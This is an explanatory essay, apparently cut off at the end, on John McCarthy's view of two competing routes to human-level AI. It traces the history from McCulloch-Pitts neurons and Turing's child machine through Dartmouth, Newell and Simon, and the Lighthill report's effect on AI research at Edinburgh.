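# Simulating the brain or programming intelligence: McCarthy's two routes to human-level AI

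## What did McCarthy mean by two routes and a race?

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American mathematician and computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name and spent more than fifty years trying to make computer programs as intelligent as people. He thought there were two ways to do it. One was to find out how people think, or how their brains work, and build a machine that does the same. The other was to study the problems that anyone pursuing goals in the world has to solve, and write programs that solve them. He expected both to succeed eventually, and saw them as being in a race to get there first. The leading AI systems in December 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text and other data. They neither copy a brain nor follow rules that a programmer wrote out, so it isn't obvious which of McCarthy's routes they took, if either, or whether they have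 decided the race.

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024), McCarthy took the lead in writing the proposal for a "Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence", which went to the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1955. The proposal was based on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy explained that he chose the name "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast", because so few of the papers in a volume he was editing dealt with making machines behave intelligently. He later invented the programming language Lisp and directed Stanford's AI laboratory from 1965 to 1980. According to Stanford's notice of a lecture he gave in 2004, which Sinderson forwarded to a mailing list in *Towards Human-level AI* (2004), "Human-level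 AI has always been McCarthy's main goal."

### What he counted as human level

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a page of questions and answers for lay readers, McCarthy (2007) described the aim of AI as writing programs that match humans at solving problems and achieving "goals in the world". He defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world".

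Both definitions concern results, and neither requires a machine to work as a person would or to resemble one. The 1955 proposal had relied more on comparison with humans, since it took the problem to be making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. By 2007 McCarthy no longer relied on an observer's judgement. He regarded Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation, as one-sided. He thought that a machine that passed was certainly intelligent, but that an intelligent machine could fail because it knew too little about people to imitate one. Testing what a machine can do is neutral between the two routes, unlike testing its likeness to humans, which would favour researchers who copied them.

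### Neurons, networks and sentences of logic

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other cells. When their total is large enough, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre. A synapse is the junction where that fibre meets the next cell. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire and others make it less likely, and some have a stronger effect than others. These strengths change with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn.

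In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a theory of how neurons might compute. Biophysicists were already doing mathematical work on networks of neurons by then, as Piccinini (2004) points out; the novelty lay in bringing logic and Turing's notion of computation to the subject. In the simplified form that textbooks now use, a model neuron takes inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each of them 0 or 1, multiplies each by a number w that stands for the strength of the connection, and adds up:

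output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≥ θ, and otherwise 0

Here θ is a threshold. A unit with two inputs of strength 1 and a threshold of 2 fires only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 1, it computes "or". In AI, a neural network is a program made of many simple connected units of roughly this kind, though modern units give graded outputs instead of 0 or 1. The connection strengths are set by training, not by hand. An automatic procedure repeatedly measures how wrong the network's answers are and adjusts each strength slightly to reduce the error.

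A sentence of formal logic is a statement in a language so strict that a machine can draw conclusions from it by rule. McCarthy liked to use birds as an example. The sentence

∀x (bird(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) → flies(x))

reads: for every x, if x is a bird and x is not a penguin, then x flies. Tell a program in the same notation that Pip is a bird and not a penguin, and it can derive that Pip flies. In logical AI, which was McCarthy's own version of the programming route, sentences like these hold everything the program knows about the world, its situation and its goals, and it decides what to do by inferring that some action would serve a goal. A person can read such a sentence, correct it, or add another beside it. In a trained network it is usually hard to point to the connection that holds the fact about penguins, because training spreads what the network has learned over a great many of them.

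### The passage about the race

McCarthy (1996) gives the fullest statement of the two routes in *From Here to Human-Level AI*, a seven-page paper for a conference on knowledge representation. McCarthy (2007) is a journal version with the same title. Between the two, he revised the text for his web page, where he quotes a 1998 textbook and counts "almost 40 years" since a 1959 paper.

In that web version McCarthy wrote that there are two approaches to human-level AI and that each presents difficulties. He did not think anyone had to decide between them, because "each should eventually succeed; it is more a race". He supported some of these claims much better than others.

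McCarthy simply asserted that there are two approaches. Researchers on the biological route study people, while those on the programming route study the world in which people act. The biological route therefore includes both psychology and brain science. McCarthy cited a 1972 book by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as the beginning of the psychological work. Since the 1950s, Newell and Simon had been writing programs that went through the same steps as students solving puzzles in elementary logic. Those programs ran on ordinary computers and contained nothing like neurons. So McCarthy's biological route is much broader than simulating the brain, which is only its most literal form.

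The two routes face different obstacles. If researchers understood the human intellect well enough they could simulate it, McCarthy wrote, but people cannot observe themselves or each other closely enough to see directly how it works. Researchers have to learn this indirectly, through theory and experiment in psychology and neurophysiology. A footnote suggests how far off he thought this was. Positron emission tomography, a scanning method that shows where tissue is using more fuel, had identified areas of the brain that consume extra glucose while a person does mental arithmetic. McCarthy commented that this would help to build AI only when someone could observe what goes on inside those areas during the arithmetic.

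The programming route, by contrast, studies things in plain view, such as tables, buildings and other people's errands, and its difficulty is conceptual. Researchers can write intelligent programs only to the extent that they understand the problems involved, and McCarthy thought they understood them rather badly. He asked readers to imagine a robot on a human scale. Its senses give it only partial information about the objects around it, far too little to determine the effects of its actions. It also has to deal with people and with facts about what it knows or could find out. People are in this position all the time, and McCarthy called it the common sense informatic situation. The facts are incomplete, and there is no fixed limit in advance on which ones may matter.

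For the claim that both routes should eventually succeed, the passage contains no argument at all. Something like one can be put together from his other writings. McCarthy (2006), in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, held that the human mind is an activity of the human brain, and that all the scientific evidence so far supports this. In his page for lay readers he added that a programmer can make a computer simulate any kind of machine. If both are true, then a program that reproduced the brain's activity closely enough ought to have the mind's abilities, and the biological route is open in principle. For the programming route he offered something closer to confidence in science generally. In the slides for his Stanford lecture, McCarthy (2004) called understanding intelligence a difficult scientific problem and remarked that people have solved lots of those. A year later an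 online magazine asked scientists for something they believed but could not prove, and McCarthy (2005), in *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, answered that human-level AI would be achieved. (His other answer was that the continuum hypothesis, a famous statement about infinite sets, is false.)

The idea of a race depends on McCarthy's conviction that both routes lead to human-level AI, so that they differ only in how long they take. If one route were a dead end, or needed a thousand years, anyone committing a career or a budget would have to choose between them.

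### How he restated it over twenty years

McCarthy received the Kyoto Prize in November 1988. *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989), the text of his Kyoto lecture, lists three approaches instead of two and does not mention a race. The three are imitating the human nervous system, studying the psychology of human intelligence, and understanding the common sense world in which people pursue their goals. He called the last the computer science approach and said it had been the most successful so far. His goal was higher than the one he set later: he wanted machines *more* capable than humans, which he thought were probably far off.

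The blogger gigasquid (2012), in *7 McCarthy Papers in 7ish Weeks*, quotes the opening of another 1989 paper by McCarthy, which introduces logic as "one path to human-level AI". In it, McCarthy contrasted understanding the common sense world with understanding "human psychology or neurophysiology", already grouping those two together. By his 1996 conference paper, the three ways had become two, and one of them included both psychology and brain science.

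McCarthy's descriptions of the rival approach still varied in whether they included psychology. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI*, McCarthy (2005) described it as attempting "to imitate, to varying extents, human neurophysiology", and left psychology out. He also left it out of both his 2006 pieces, one of which described the approach as "imitating the nervous system". He included it again in the 2007 page, which described researchers as imitating people's "psychology or physiology". He may not have meant much by these changes, since most of them come from abstracts and introductions, where he was moving quickly to his own subject. His description of the programming route hardly varied over the same period, although he called it the computer science approach in 1988, the engineering approach in 2004 and 2006, and the "phenomenal" approach in 2007.

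McCarthy's placement of learning and evolution is more puzzling. On one slide from 2004, he gave neural networks as his example of the biological approach, and said they should work eventually but would have to take a more general approach. He put genetic algorithms under engineering, beside logic. A genetic algorithm varies programs or designs at random, keeps the best, recombines those, and repeats. That copies a biological process at least as directly as a neural network does, so he can't have used inspiration from biology as his test for the biological approach. Perhaps he meant only imitation of humans, since he labeled the biological approach "imitate human" on that slide and humans don't carry out natural selection. On the 2007 page, he listed neural networks under a branch of AI he called learning from experience, gave genetic programming its own branch, and connected neither to his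 two lines of research. He doesn't seem to have settled on where to put programs that become capable through training.

Whenever McCarthy said which route was ahead, he named the one he worked on himself. In 1988 he said the computer science approach had had the most success, and in 2004 he said engineering was "presently ahead". In the web version of the race paper, he gave his opinion that the best results in AI so far had come from using and extending mathematical logic. He was more even-handed in October 2006, when he said that neither approach had achieved human-level AI and that it would be "silly" to abandon one and put all the resources into the other.

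The best-known version of the image is on the 2007 page: "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking." McCarthy could have written this line at any time from November 1996, when he began the file, to 2007. He began it in the same year as the conference paper, and the page still refers to the most commonly used textbook "in 1997". The line may therefore not be a late judgment on fifty years of research, and it would be unsafe to conclude that he started out seeing a race and ended up disappointed by its pace.

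McCarthy's confidence in the biological approach also varied. In the race paper he wrote that it "should" succeed, and in 2004 he said that it should work, but with a reservation. In the spring of 2006 he said that it "may also work", and on the 2007 page he again said that both approaches should succeed. His confidence shows no clear trend, and he did not say in any of these statements that the biological approach would fail.

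### Five years or five hundred

McCarthy would not say when the race might end. "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years," he wrote on a slide in 2004, repeating a range he had given since 1972. The abstract of the 2007 journal version opens with the same range, then adds that he would be "inclined to bet on this 21st century". Neither sentence is in the abstract of the web version.

His reason was that new ideas were almost certainly necessary. People can make a rough forecast of progress that comes from doing more of something they already know how to do. They can't do that for an idea no one has had yet, because they don't know what it is or how many others have to come first. McCarthy thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. In the 2004 slides he rejected the idea that more of the same would be enough, whether that meant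 another factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more entries in Cyc (a very large hand-built collection of common sense facts), or bigger neural nets. He also rejected the suggestion, which he attributed to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that AI performance doubles every two years.

He may have learned this caution from experience. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites a 1988 claim by the roboticist Hans Moravec that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec called the goal "then-plausible". If Moravec was right, McCarthy gave up on deadlines within nine years of founding the project.

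### What a race commits him to

McCarthy could call the two routes a race because he defined their shared goal, human-level AI, by what a program can do. A neuroscientist who mainly wants to explain the brain, or a psychologist who wants a faithful model of human error, has a different goal. McCarthy doubted that many AI researchers had such goals. He wrote on the 2007 page that the human mind has a lot of peculiarities, and that he wasn't sure anyone was serious about imitating all of them.

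McCarthy said much less about where the finishing line is. On the same page, he wrote that intelligence consists of many mechanisms, so whether a machine is intelligent is not a yes-or-no question. Programs had some of these mechanisms and lacked others. They might already have abilities that children do not normally develop until their teens, yet lack some that two-year-olds have. A program could therefore reach human level in some abilities before others, and observers could disagree for years about whether it had finished. McCarthy offered particular demands instead of a test. In 2005 he complained that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web. His 2004 slides have a longer list: a human-level agent must take in new information without a person redesigning it, revise its own concepts in light of experience, know about other agents and their likes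 and fears, and reason about hypothetical events, such as what would have happened if another car had come over the hill. He did not say how many of these a program would have to manage, or how well.

He also left open how separate the two routes are. He wrote in 2007 that they "interact to some extent", and his example was that people can learn something about making machines solve problems by watching others, or themselves, solve them. More important, he thought that both routes faced the same problems. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy (1998) set out to describe the remaining tasks "independent of the AI methodology chosen". For a lecture in Toronto in 2000, he wrote that he emphasized logical AI but that the problems "arise also in biological approaches". He made the same point about his 2004 list of demands, which he said held whether the agent was based on logic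 or imitated biology, as a neural net does.

If he was right about this, the biological route doesn't avoid the difficulties of common sense, and a machine copied from the brain would have to cope with them as brains do. But neither side could necessarily use the other's solutions. A logician who finds a good way to write down exceptions to a rule hasn't shown how to get a network of neurons to handle them, and a scientist who copied a working brain closely enough might build a machine that handles exceptions well without being able to write down how it does so.

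## How did programming intelligence separate from the study of brains?

In the 1940s, few people who thought about intelligent machines treated brains and computers as separate subjects. McCulloch and Pitts designed the model neurons in their 1943 paper to explain how a brain might compute, and engineers soon found them useful for thinking about machines. The historian Tara Abraham notes that later writers have credited the paper with a part in the design of digital computers and called it fundamental to AI and to connectionism, the study of neural networks. The mathematician John von Neumann helped invent the stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory so users can change its task without rewiring it. He described such machines as having organs and memories, and spent the end of his working life on lectures comparing them with brains. A history column in Communications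 of the ACM reports that he ended up doubtful, arguing that real neurons mix analog and digital mechanisms and so aren't truly equivalent to switches.

McCarthy came away from a conference about brains wanting to work on artificial intelligence. In September 1948, as he was starting graduate work in mathematics at the California Institute of Technology, he went to some sessions of the Hixon Symposium on Cerebral Mechanisms in Behavior. Von Neumann, McCulloch and many well-known psychologists and neurophysiologists were there. When McCarthy reread the proceedings before his 1988 Kyoto lecture, he found that nobody had mentioned making computers intelligent, though for decades he had remembered that as the subject of the meeting. Von Neumann had talked about building reliable machines from unreliable parts and about machines that reproduce themselves. Although he knew a great deal about logic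 and computers, he did not propose programming a computer to behave intelligently or using logic to state facts about the world.

### Turing's case for writing programs

Alan Turing had already proposed programming intelligence. In 1936 he had described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine when given a description of it. A researcher with such a machine can write a new program for each theory of intelligence instead of building new hardware. In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing said he wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and suggested that it might do so by altering its own instructions.

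Turing discussed where to start in a 1948 paper that remained unpublished until long after his death. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Turing considered imitating a complete person, whose brain would be too big for its body and would operate it by remote control. He decided that the sensors and motors of the day might not be good enough, and recommended beginning with games and cryptography, where a machine hardly needs a body. But the same paper also describes networks of simple units connected at random, which he thought of as a crude model of a nervous system, and discusses how to train them.

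In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of program and data to hold its own in his imitation game. He reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily at that rate could finish the job in fifty years (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). He wanted a quicker method, and proposed writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it.

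Turing hoped that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and a lot of blank sheets. The programmer would write the mechanism, and a teacher would fill the sheets, partly by rewards and punishments. Nobody would get the child program right the first time, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He also thought that one version of the child program might have a complete system of logical inference built in.

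The child machine is hard to assign to either of McCarthy's routes. It is a program and may contain logic, but it is modeled on human development, and most of what it knows comes from its education. On his 2007 page for lay readers, McCarthy said that people had been proposing child machines since the 1940s and that one would eventually work. He added that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

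Turing's argument had little influence at first. His 1950 paper appeared in a philosophy journal, and McCarthy recalled that it did not become well known until a popular anthology reprinted it in 1956. McCarthy, Newell and Simon all had to arrive at the idea of programming intelligence for themselves.

### Two ideas McCarthy gave up

When McCarthy began thinking about AI in 1948, he knew little about logic or computers. His first idea was a mathematical theory of a brain learning about its surroundings. He treated the brain as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states whose next state depends on its present state and its input. The environment was another automaton connected to the first. Because a brain doesn't know what its environment is like, McCarthy imagined a collection of possible environments, each with a probability.

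He could then use entropy, which in information theory measures uncertainty. If there are N equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂ N bits, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which one is true. Suppose that there are eight equally likely environments, and that they differ only in which of eight boxes has food in it. At the start the brain's state is unrelated to the position of the food, and the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. After the brain has explored for a while, suppose its state depends on the environment closely enough to narrow the food down to two boxes. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the brain has learned 2 bits. In modern notation, with E for the environment and B for the state of the brain, the amount learned is

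H(E) − H(E | B)

where H(E) is the entropy at the start and H(E | B) is the average entropy that remains once the brain's state is known.

McCarthy never tried to publish this idea. He came to think it was a bad one because he couldn't see how to use a collection of environments to represent specific facts about our own world. To represent the fact that the chemist's shuts at six, for example, someone would have to pick out every possible environment in which it does. Each of those is a complete specification of how a world behaves, and nobody could write down even one. The measure also shows only how much the brain has learned, not what it has learned, because 2 bits about the food count the same as 2 bits about the chemist's. McCarthy later called a scheme like this "epistemologically inadequate", meaning that it can't express the information people actually have.

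The objection is good if a person has to write the knowledge in, but weaker against a machine that learns its knowledge through training. Developers train today's language models by reducing their error in predicting the next piece of text. This error, measured in bits, is closely related to McCarthy's quantity, and developers can reduce it without listing the possible worlds.

His second idea left the brain out completely. He called a problem well defined if there is a mechanical method for testing proposed solutions. Suppose the problem is to find a whole number between 1 and 391 that divides 391 exactly. A Turing machine can test any candidate by division and output "yes" or "no". Solving the problem means working backward from "yes" to a candidate that produces it, so McCarthy described problem solving as inverting the functions that Turing machines compute. A machine can always do this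 by brute force, here by trying 2, then 3, then 4, until it reaches 17, but on large problems this takes far too long.

McCarthy wrote the paper during the summer of 1952. McCarthy (1987) recalled that he and the young mathematician Marvin Minsky were both at Bell Laboratories that summer, in the group of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1988 he still thought the definition of a problem was sound, though perhaps obvious, but he also judged the theory epistemologically inadequate. He did not explain why in the lecture. Presumably he meant that a test for solutions leaves out most of what helps a person to find one. If you have lost your keys, you can easily test whether a given set is yours. But to find them you need to know that you had them when you came in and have only been in the kitchen since, and the test doesn't include that.

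The paper appeared in *Automata Studies* (1956), which McCarthy and Shannon edited. McCarthy said that neither he nor any of the other contributors had yet realized that the stored-program computer was the right vehicle for AI. He realized it in the summer of 1955, when Nathaniel Rochester hired him for IBM's research department at Poughkeepsie. There he learned to program an IBM 702, and from then on he thought of AI as writing intelligent programs. Rochester was using computers to simulate networks of nerve cells at the time, so McCarthy learned the programming route from someone who was also working on the biological one.

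### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, Minsky, Rochester and Shannon signed McCarthy's proposal for a summer study at Dartmouth College, where he was teaching. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) called for ten men to work for two months. It conjectured that a machine could simulate any precisely described feature of intelligence. This did not favour either route, because a precise description might come from studying a brain or a task.

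Their list of topics was just as mixed. One was the possibility that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. Another was "neuron nets", where they asked how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that it forms concepts. They named several people who had worked on this, including McCulloch, Pitts, Minsky and Rochester, and said there were partial results but the problem needed more theory. The short biographies at the end show how close the group was to brain research. Minsky had built a machine to simulate learning in nerve nets and had written his doctoral thesis on them. Rochester was using his simulations to test theories in neurophysiology. McCarthy listed among his interests "the relation of a brain model to its environment", which sounds much like the entropy theory he had given up.

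One passage of the proposal favours programming. McCarthy and colleagues conceded that the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the higher functions of the brain, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". This matters to the choice of route because, if capacity were the main obstacle, AI researchers could reasonably wait for bigger machines. They had no real evidence that programming was the major obstacle. Brooks points out that there were only a handful of digital computers in the world at the time, none with more than a few tens of kilobytes of memory. Nobody has since written a program that comes near human-level AI on a machine that small, though it's hard to prove that nobody could. McCarthy was still saying much the same thing about faster computers in 2004.

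The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, and the workshop met in the summer of 1956. Hertog reports in Dartmouth's alumni magazine that McCulloch visited briefly and talked about his idea that people's brains are Turing machines. Minsky presented a plan for a program that would prove theorems in plane geometry. It would check statements against a diagram in memory and try to prove only those that looked true. Rochester liked the plan and hired Herbert Gelernter to carry it out at IBM, with McCarthy as a consultant. So within a year of the proposal, its two experts on nerve nets, Minsky and Rochester, had taken up a program that manipulated symbols and contained no neurons.

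McCarthy himself had little to show at Dartmouth. By the autumn of 1957, when he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he was convinced that logic was the key formalism for AI, and in 1958 he proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would reason from facts stated in logic. That autumn MIT gave him and Minsky a large room, a key punch, a secretary, two programmers and six graduate students. Research on trainable networks continued elsewhere, most famously on Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, but the founders of the leading American AI laboratories were by then writing programs.

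### Programs that copied the way people solve problems

Some of those founders still studied people. McCarthy thought the most interesting work at Dartmouth was the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that proved theorems in elementary logic. The two were working at the RAND Corporation, a research body set up to support the US Air Force, and their colleague Clifford Shaw had to fit the program into the tiny memory of RAND's computer. The program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for an axiom or an earlier theorem from which that statement would follow. If one step wasn't enough, it treated the missing step as a new problem. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic.

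The Logic Theorist used heuristics, rules of thumb that usually save work but sometimes miss the answer, instead of searching through all possible proofs. Newell and Simon thought that people did the same. McCarthy's description of the program as a simulation of students at work better fits its successor, the General Problem Solver of 1957. Newell and Simon had students talk aloud while they worked, then compared the transcripts line by line with that program's steps.

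The General Problem Solver compares what it has with what it wants, finds a difference, and looks for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. One of its logic exercises was to turn R · (∼P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P) · R, where the dot stands for "and", ∼ for "not", ⊃ for "implies" and ∨ for "or". A solution goes like this:

1. R is on the left and should be on the right. A rule allows the two sides of an "and" to change places, which gives (∼P ⊃ Q) · R.
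2. The bracket contains "implies" where it should contain "or". Another rule turns "not P implies Q" into "P or Q", which gives (P ∨ Q) · R.
3. P and Q are in the wrong order, so the program swaps them and gets (Q ∨ P) · R.

If the program selects an operation that can't be applied yet, it sets a new goal of making that operation applicable. Newell and Simon's everyday example was a father who has to take his son to nursery school. The difference between where the son is and where he needs to be is distance. A car reduces distance, but the father's car won't start without a new battery, so getting a battery becomes a new goal.

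Newell and Simon called this method means-ends analysis, and it was both a psychological theory and a programming technique. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute built it into STRIPS, a program that planned a robot's actions, without any interest in whether people plan that way. McCarthy also borrowed from Newell and Simon. He disliked the programming language they had invented for their work, but its central idea, processing lists of symbols, impressed him and he used it in Lisp. Newell and Simon considered logic a good way to study human thinking because people find it hard, whereas McCarthy wanted to use it as the language in which a program holds its knowledge. In McCarthy's terms they were on the biological route, but everything they built consisted of symbols and rules, which made it much closer to his own work than to a simulation of neurons.

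Their success also encouraged some reckless forecasts. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) quotes Simon's 1960 prediction that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organizations. By the early 1970s, funders were comparing such promises with the results.

### Lighthill's bridge

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, asked Sir James Lighthill for his opinion of AI. Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge known for his work on fluids, spent about two months reading and talking to researchers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill (1972) sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, or replacing people with machines for particular purposes such as reading print or assembling products. Category C was computer-based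 research on the central nervous system, in which he included psychology as well as neurobiology. He thought both had clear aims and had made respectable, if disappointing, progress.

Category B was everything in between. The letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", by which Lighthill meant devices that mimic human abilities without doing any useful job. He included computer chess and the programs that solved puzzles about coloured blocks on a table. He wrote that such work was "justified primarily" by its contributions to the other two categories and the connections it made between them. Since he thought it had contributed rather little to them, he doubted that AI was a coherent field and predicted that the field would split in two within 25 years.

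His categories do not match McCarthy's routes exactly, because category C aims to explain the nervous system and McCarthy's biological route aims to build a machine. But the programming route, McCarthy's life's work, clearly belongs in category B, because it studies problems in general instead of automating a particular industry, and it doesn't study the nervous system.

Lighthill also made a technical argument, about the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 10 choices at each step, there are 100 million ways to take 8 steps, and every further step multiplies the number by 10. So methods that work on a small problem are useless on a large one unless something cuts down the search. Lighthill found that programs succeeded only when programmers had supplied a lot of detailed human knowledge about the problem. The best chess programs had reached the level of a good club player, and he mostly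 credited the people who had worked out how the programs should evaluate a position.

In *What is science for?*, the historian Jon Agar (2020) traces the criticism to Lighthill's lifelong principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. In a mid-1960s survey for the same council, Donald Michie, the founder of AI research at Edinburgh, had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, research on the nervous system at the other and a bridge between them. Lighthill's three categories are so similar that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken them, directly or indirectly, from Michie, who became one of his angriest critics.

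### McCarthy's reply

The council published the report in 1973 with comments from four other scientists, and McCarthy reviewed the collection for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* the following year. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that the three categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity, which he described as studying "the structure of information and the structure of problem solving processes" independently of any application and of how animals or humans solve problems. He was slightly unfair to Lighthill, whom he reported as saying that bridge work was worthwhile "only in so far as it contributes to the other categories", when Lighthill had written "primarily" rather than "only". His objection still holds, because Lighthill never considered that AI might have a subject matter of its own.

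McCarthy thought that intelligence could be studied separately from brains, for two main reasons. First, animals, people and machines all act in the same world, where objects move and actions have effects that are only partly known, so they face many of the same problems. Second, he thought that the way to solve a problem depends more on what kind of problem it is than on who or what is solving it. Playing chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is made of neurons or transistors. Any solver also has to pick out the few relevant facts from everything it has learned, and be able to break a problem into parts that it can think about separately.

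Lighthill had praised an automatic landing system for aircraft that used ordinary control engineering and did better than human pilots. McCarthy agreed that this didn't need AI, since radio signals give the aircraft's exact position and someone guarantees that the runway is clear. He said a machine would need AI to land without radio on a dirt strip that might have cows on it, because it would have to find the strip by sight and distinguish it from roads. He also replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that the purpose of heuristics is to reduce it.

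McCarthy also criticized his own field, AI, which he judged "only moderately successful". He complained of the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what anyone could learn from it. He named the General Problem Solver among the all-purpose schemes whose inventors' predictions had not come true.

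### Does the problem matter more than the solver?

The programming route needs McCarthy's premise, or something like it. If problem solving depended mainly on the solver, studying problems would teach researchers little about how to build a solver, and they would do better to study the human brain, the one good example they have.

Chess supports him up to a point. Every strong program since then has looked ahead, as people do. But in the same review McCarthy predicted that master-level chess would take more than better search methods, because a program would have to recognize the patterns that human players call chess ideas. In 1983 Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, reached master level mainly by searching very fast. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while examining about 200 million positions a second. A grandmaster can examine only a tiny fraction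 as many and compensates by recognizing which moves are worth examining. Chess required both people and machines to look ahead, but how much they searched and how much they relied on recognizing patterns depended heavily on their hardware.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who defended category B in the council's volume, Lighthill (1973), gave another example, which was that people can keep only about seven items in short-term memory at once. He regarded this limit as an accident of the human brain that basic AI research could ignore and that only those who wanted to model people should reproduce. That fits McCarthy's view. But one of McCarthy's examples of something every solver needs is the ability to split a problem into separate parts, and a creature that can hold only seven things in mind needs to do that more often than a machine with a vast memory. The apparently general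 need to split problems may therefore partly reflect the limits of the people who have been solving them.

The landing system raises a different difficulty. A pilot and an autopilot land the aircraft by quite different means, which McCarthy explained by saying that the autopilot has an easier problem. He was right about the autopilot, but if the problem includes the information and computing power available to the solver, then the definition of the problem includes part of the solver. The premise then claims much less, so it is much less likely to be wrong.

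The modest version of the premise is reasonable, since difficult problems do have some requirements that every solver must meet. These requirements give the programming route a subject that can be studied independently of nerve cells. Studying people is still useful, because watching how they meet the requirements, as Newell and Simon did, is a good way to discover them. McCarthy thought that AI had done far more for psychology than for neurophysiology, because it had given psychologists the confidence to explain behaviour by complicated internal structures that nobody can observe directly.

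### Edinburgh divides

The quarrel was sharpest at Edinburgh, where the university had put both kinds of researcher in one department. Michie had founded it to work out how to design intelligent robots. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a theoretical chemist, and Richard Gregory, a psychologist, moved there from Cambridge in 1967 because they hoped computer models would help explain the mind. Howe (2007), who later ran the department, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that there were serious disagreements from the outset about what AI was for, and Gregory left in 1970.

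In his comments for the council, Longuet-Higgins argued that the main justification for AI was the light it threw on human thought. He thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software, so Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, slightly overstates their agreement when he puts Longuet-Higgins "firmly on Lighthill's side". Longuet-Higgins argued that understanding how a computer works requires knowing about its programs and languages as well as its circuits, and that psychologists ask the same sort of question about people. He expected the most valuable work for some time to be programs that expressed abstract theories of human abilities, not mathematical models of the brain. He also had some sympathy for Sutherland's proposal that the B should stand for "basic". He suggested the name "cognitive science" for all the subjects concerned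 with thought and perception.

Michie wanted a science that belonged to neither end of the dumbbell. He called it intelligence theory, the study of the design principles of intelligent systems wherever they are found. He wrote that robots were to this science what wind tunnels are to aerodynamics. Aerodynamics is the bridge between making aircraft and studying the flight of birds, and he thought it would be silly to describe the building of wind tunnels that way. His view was close to McCarthy's, but he admitted that the equivalent theory for intelligence was still primitive. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, doubted that there was much theory to find, and remarked that the middle ground between studying people and making machines do useful things might be to make machines "do complicated and useless things".

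In 1974, after a university review, Edinburgh moved Michie into a small unit of his own, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. Bushell says that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report. Williams (2024), in a history of AI at Edinburgh, writes that the department was down to four academic staff by 1979. Howe describes a decade-long loss of confidence among British academics, lasting until 1983, when the government's Alvey Programme for information technology brought new funds and the department began its growth to fifteen academic staff.

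It isn't clear how much of this Lighthill caused. Howe says that the council commissioned the report because it had heard about the feuding at Edinburgh, and Agar shows that it gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, so it may already have been losing patience. Communications of the ACM says that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, but Agar's evidence of a steer doesn't establish that. Outside Britain the damage is harder to find. Lighthill had expected the field between automation and brain science to wither, but membership of its main American society, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in the middle of 1978.

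## What does the programming route require, and how far did it get?

Lighthill had complained that AI programs succeeded only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the problem. McCarthy also thought that programmers were doing too much of the work. In his paper about the race, he argued that the key to human-level AI is making systems that succeed in the common sense informatic situation, where the facts that may matter aren't fixed in advance. He thought almost all AI programs until then had worked in a *bounded* informatic situation, where a person has already decided what to take into account.

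Scientific theories are bounded in the same way. An astronomer who calculates a comet's orbit from gravity alone leaves out the gas escaping from the comet. If the gas turns out to matter, a person has to make a new theory. Using probability doesn't remove the difficulty, because someone has to lay out the possibilities before assigning them probabilities.

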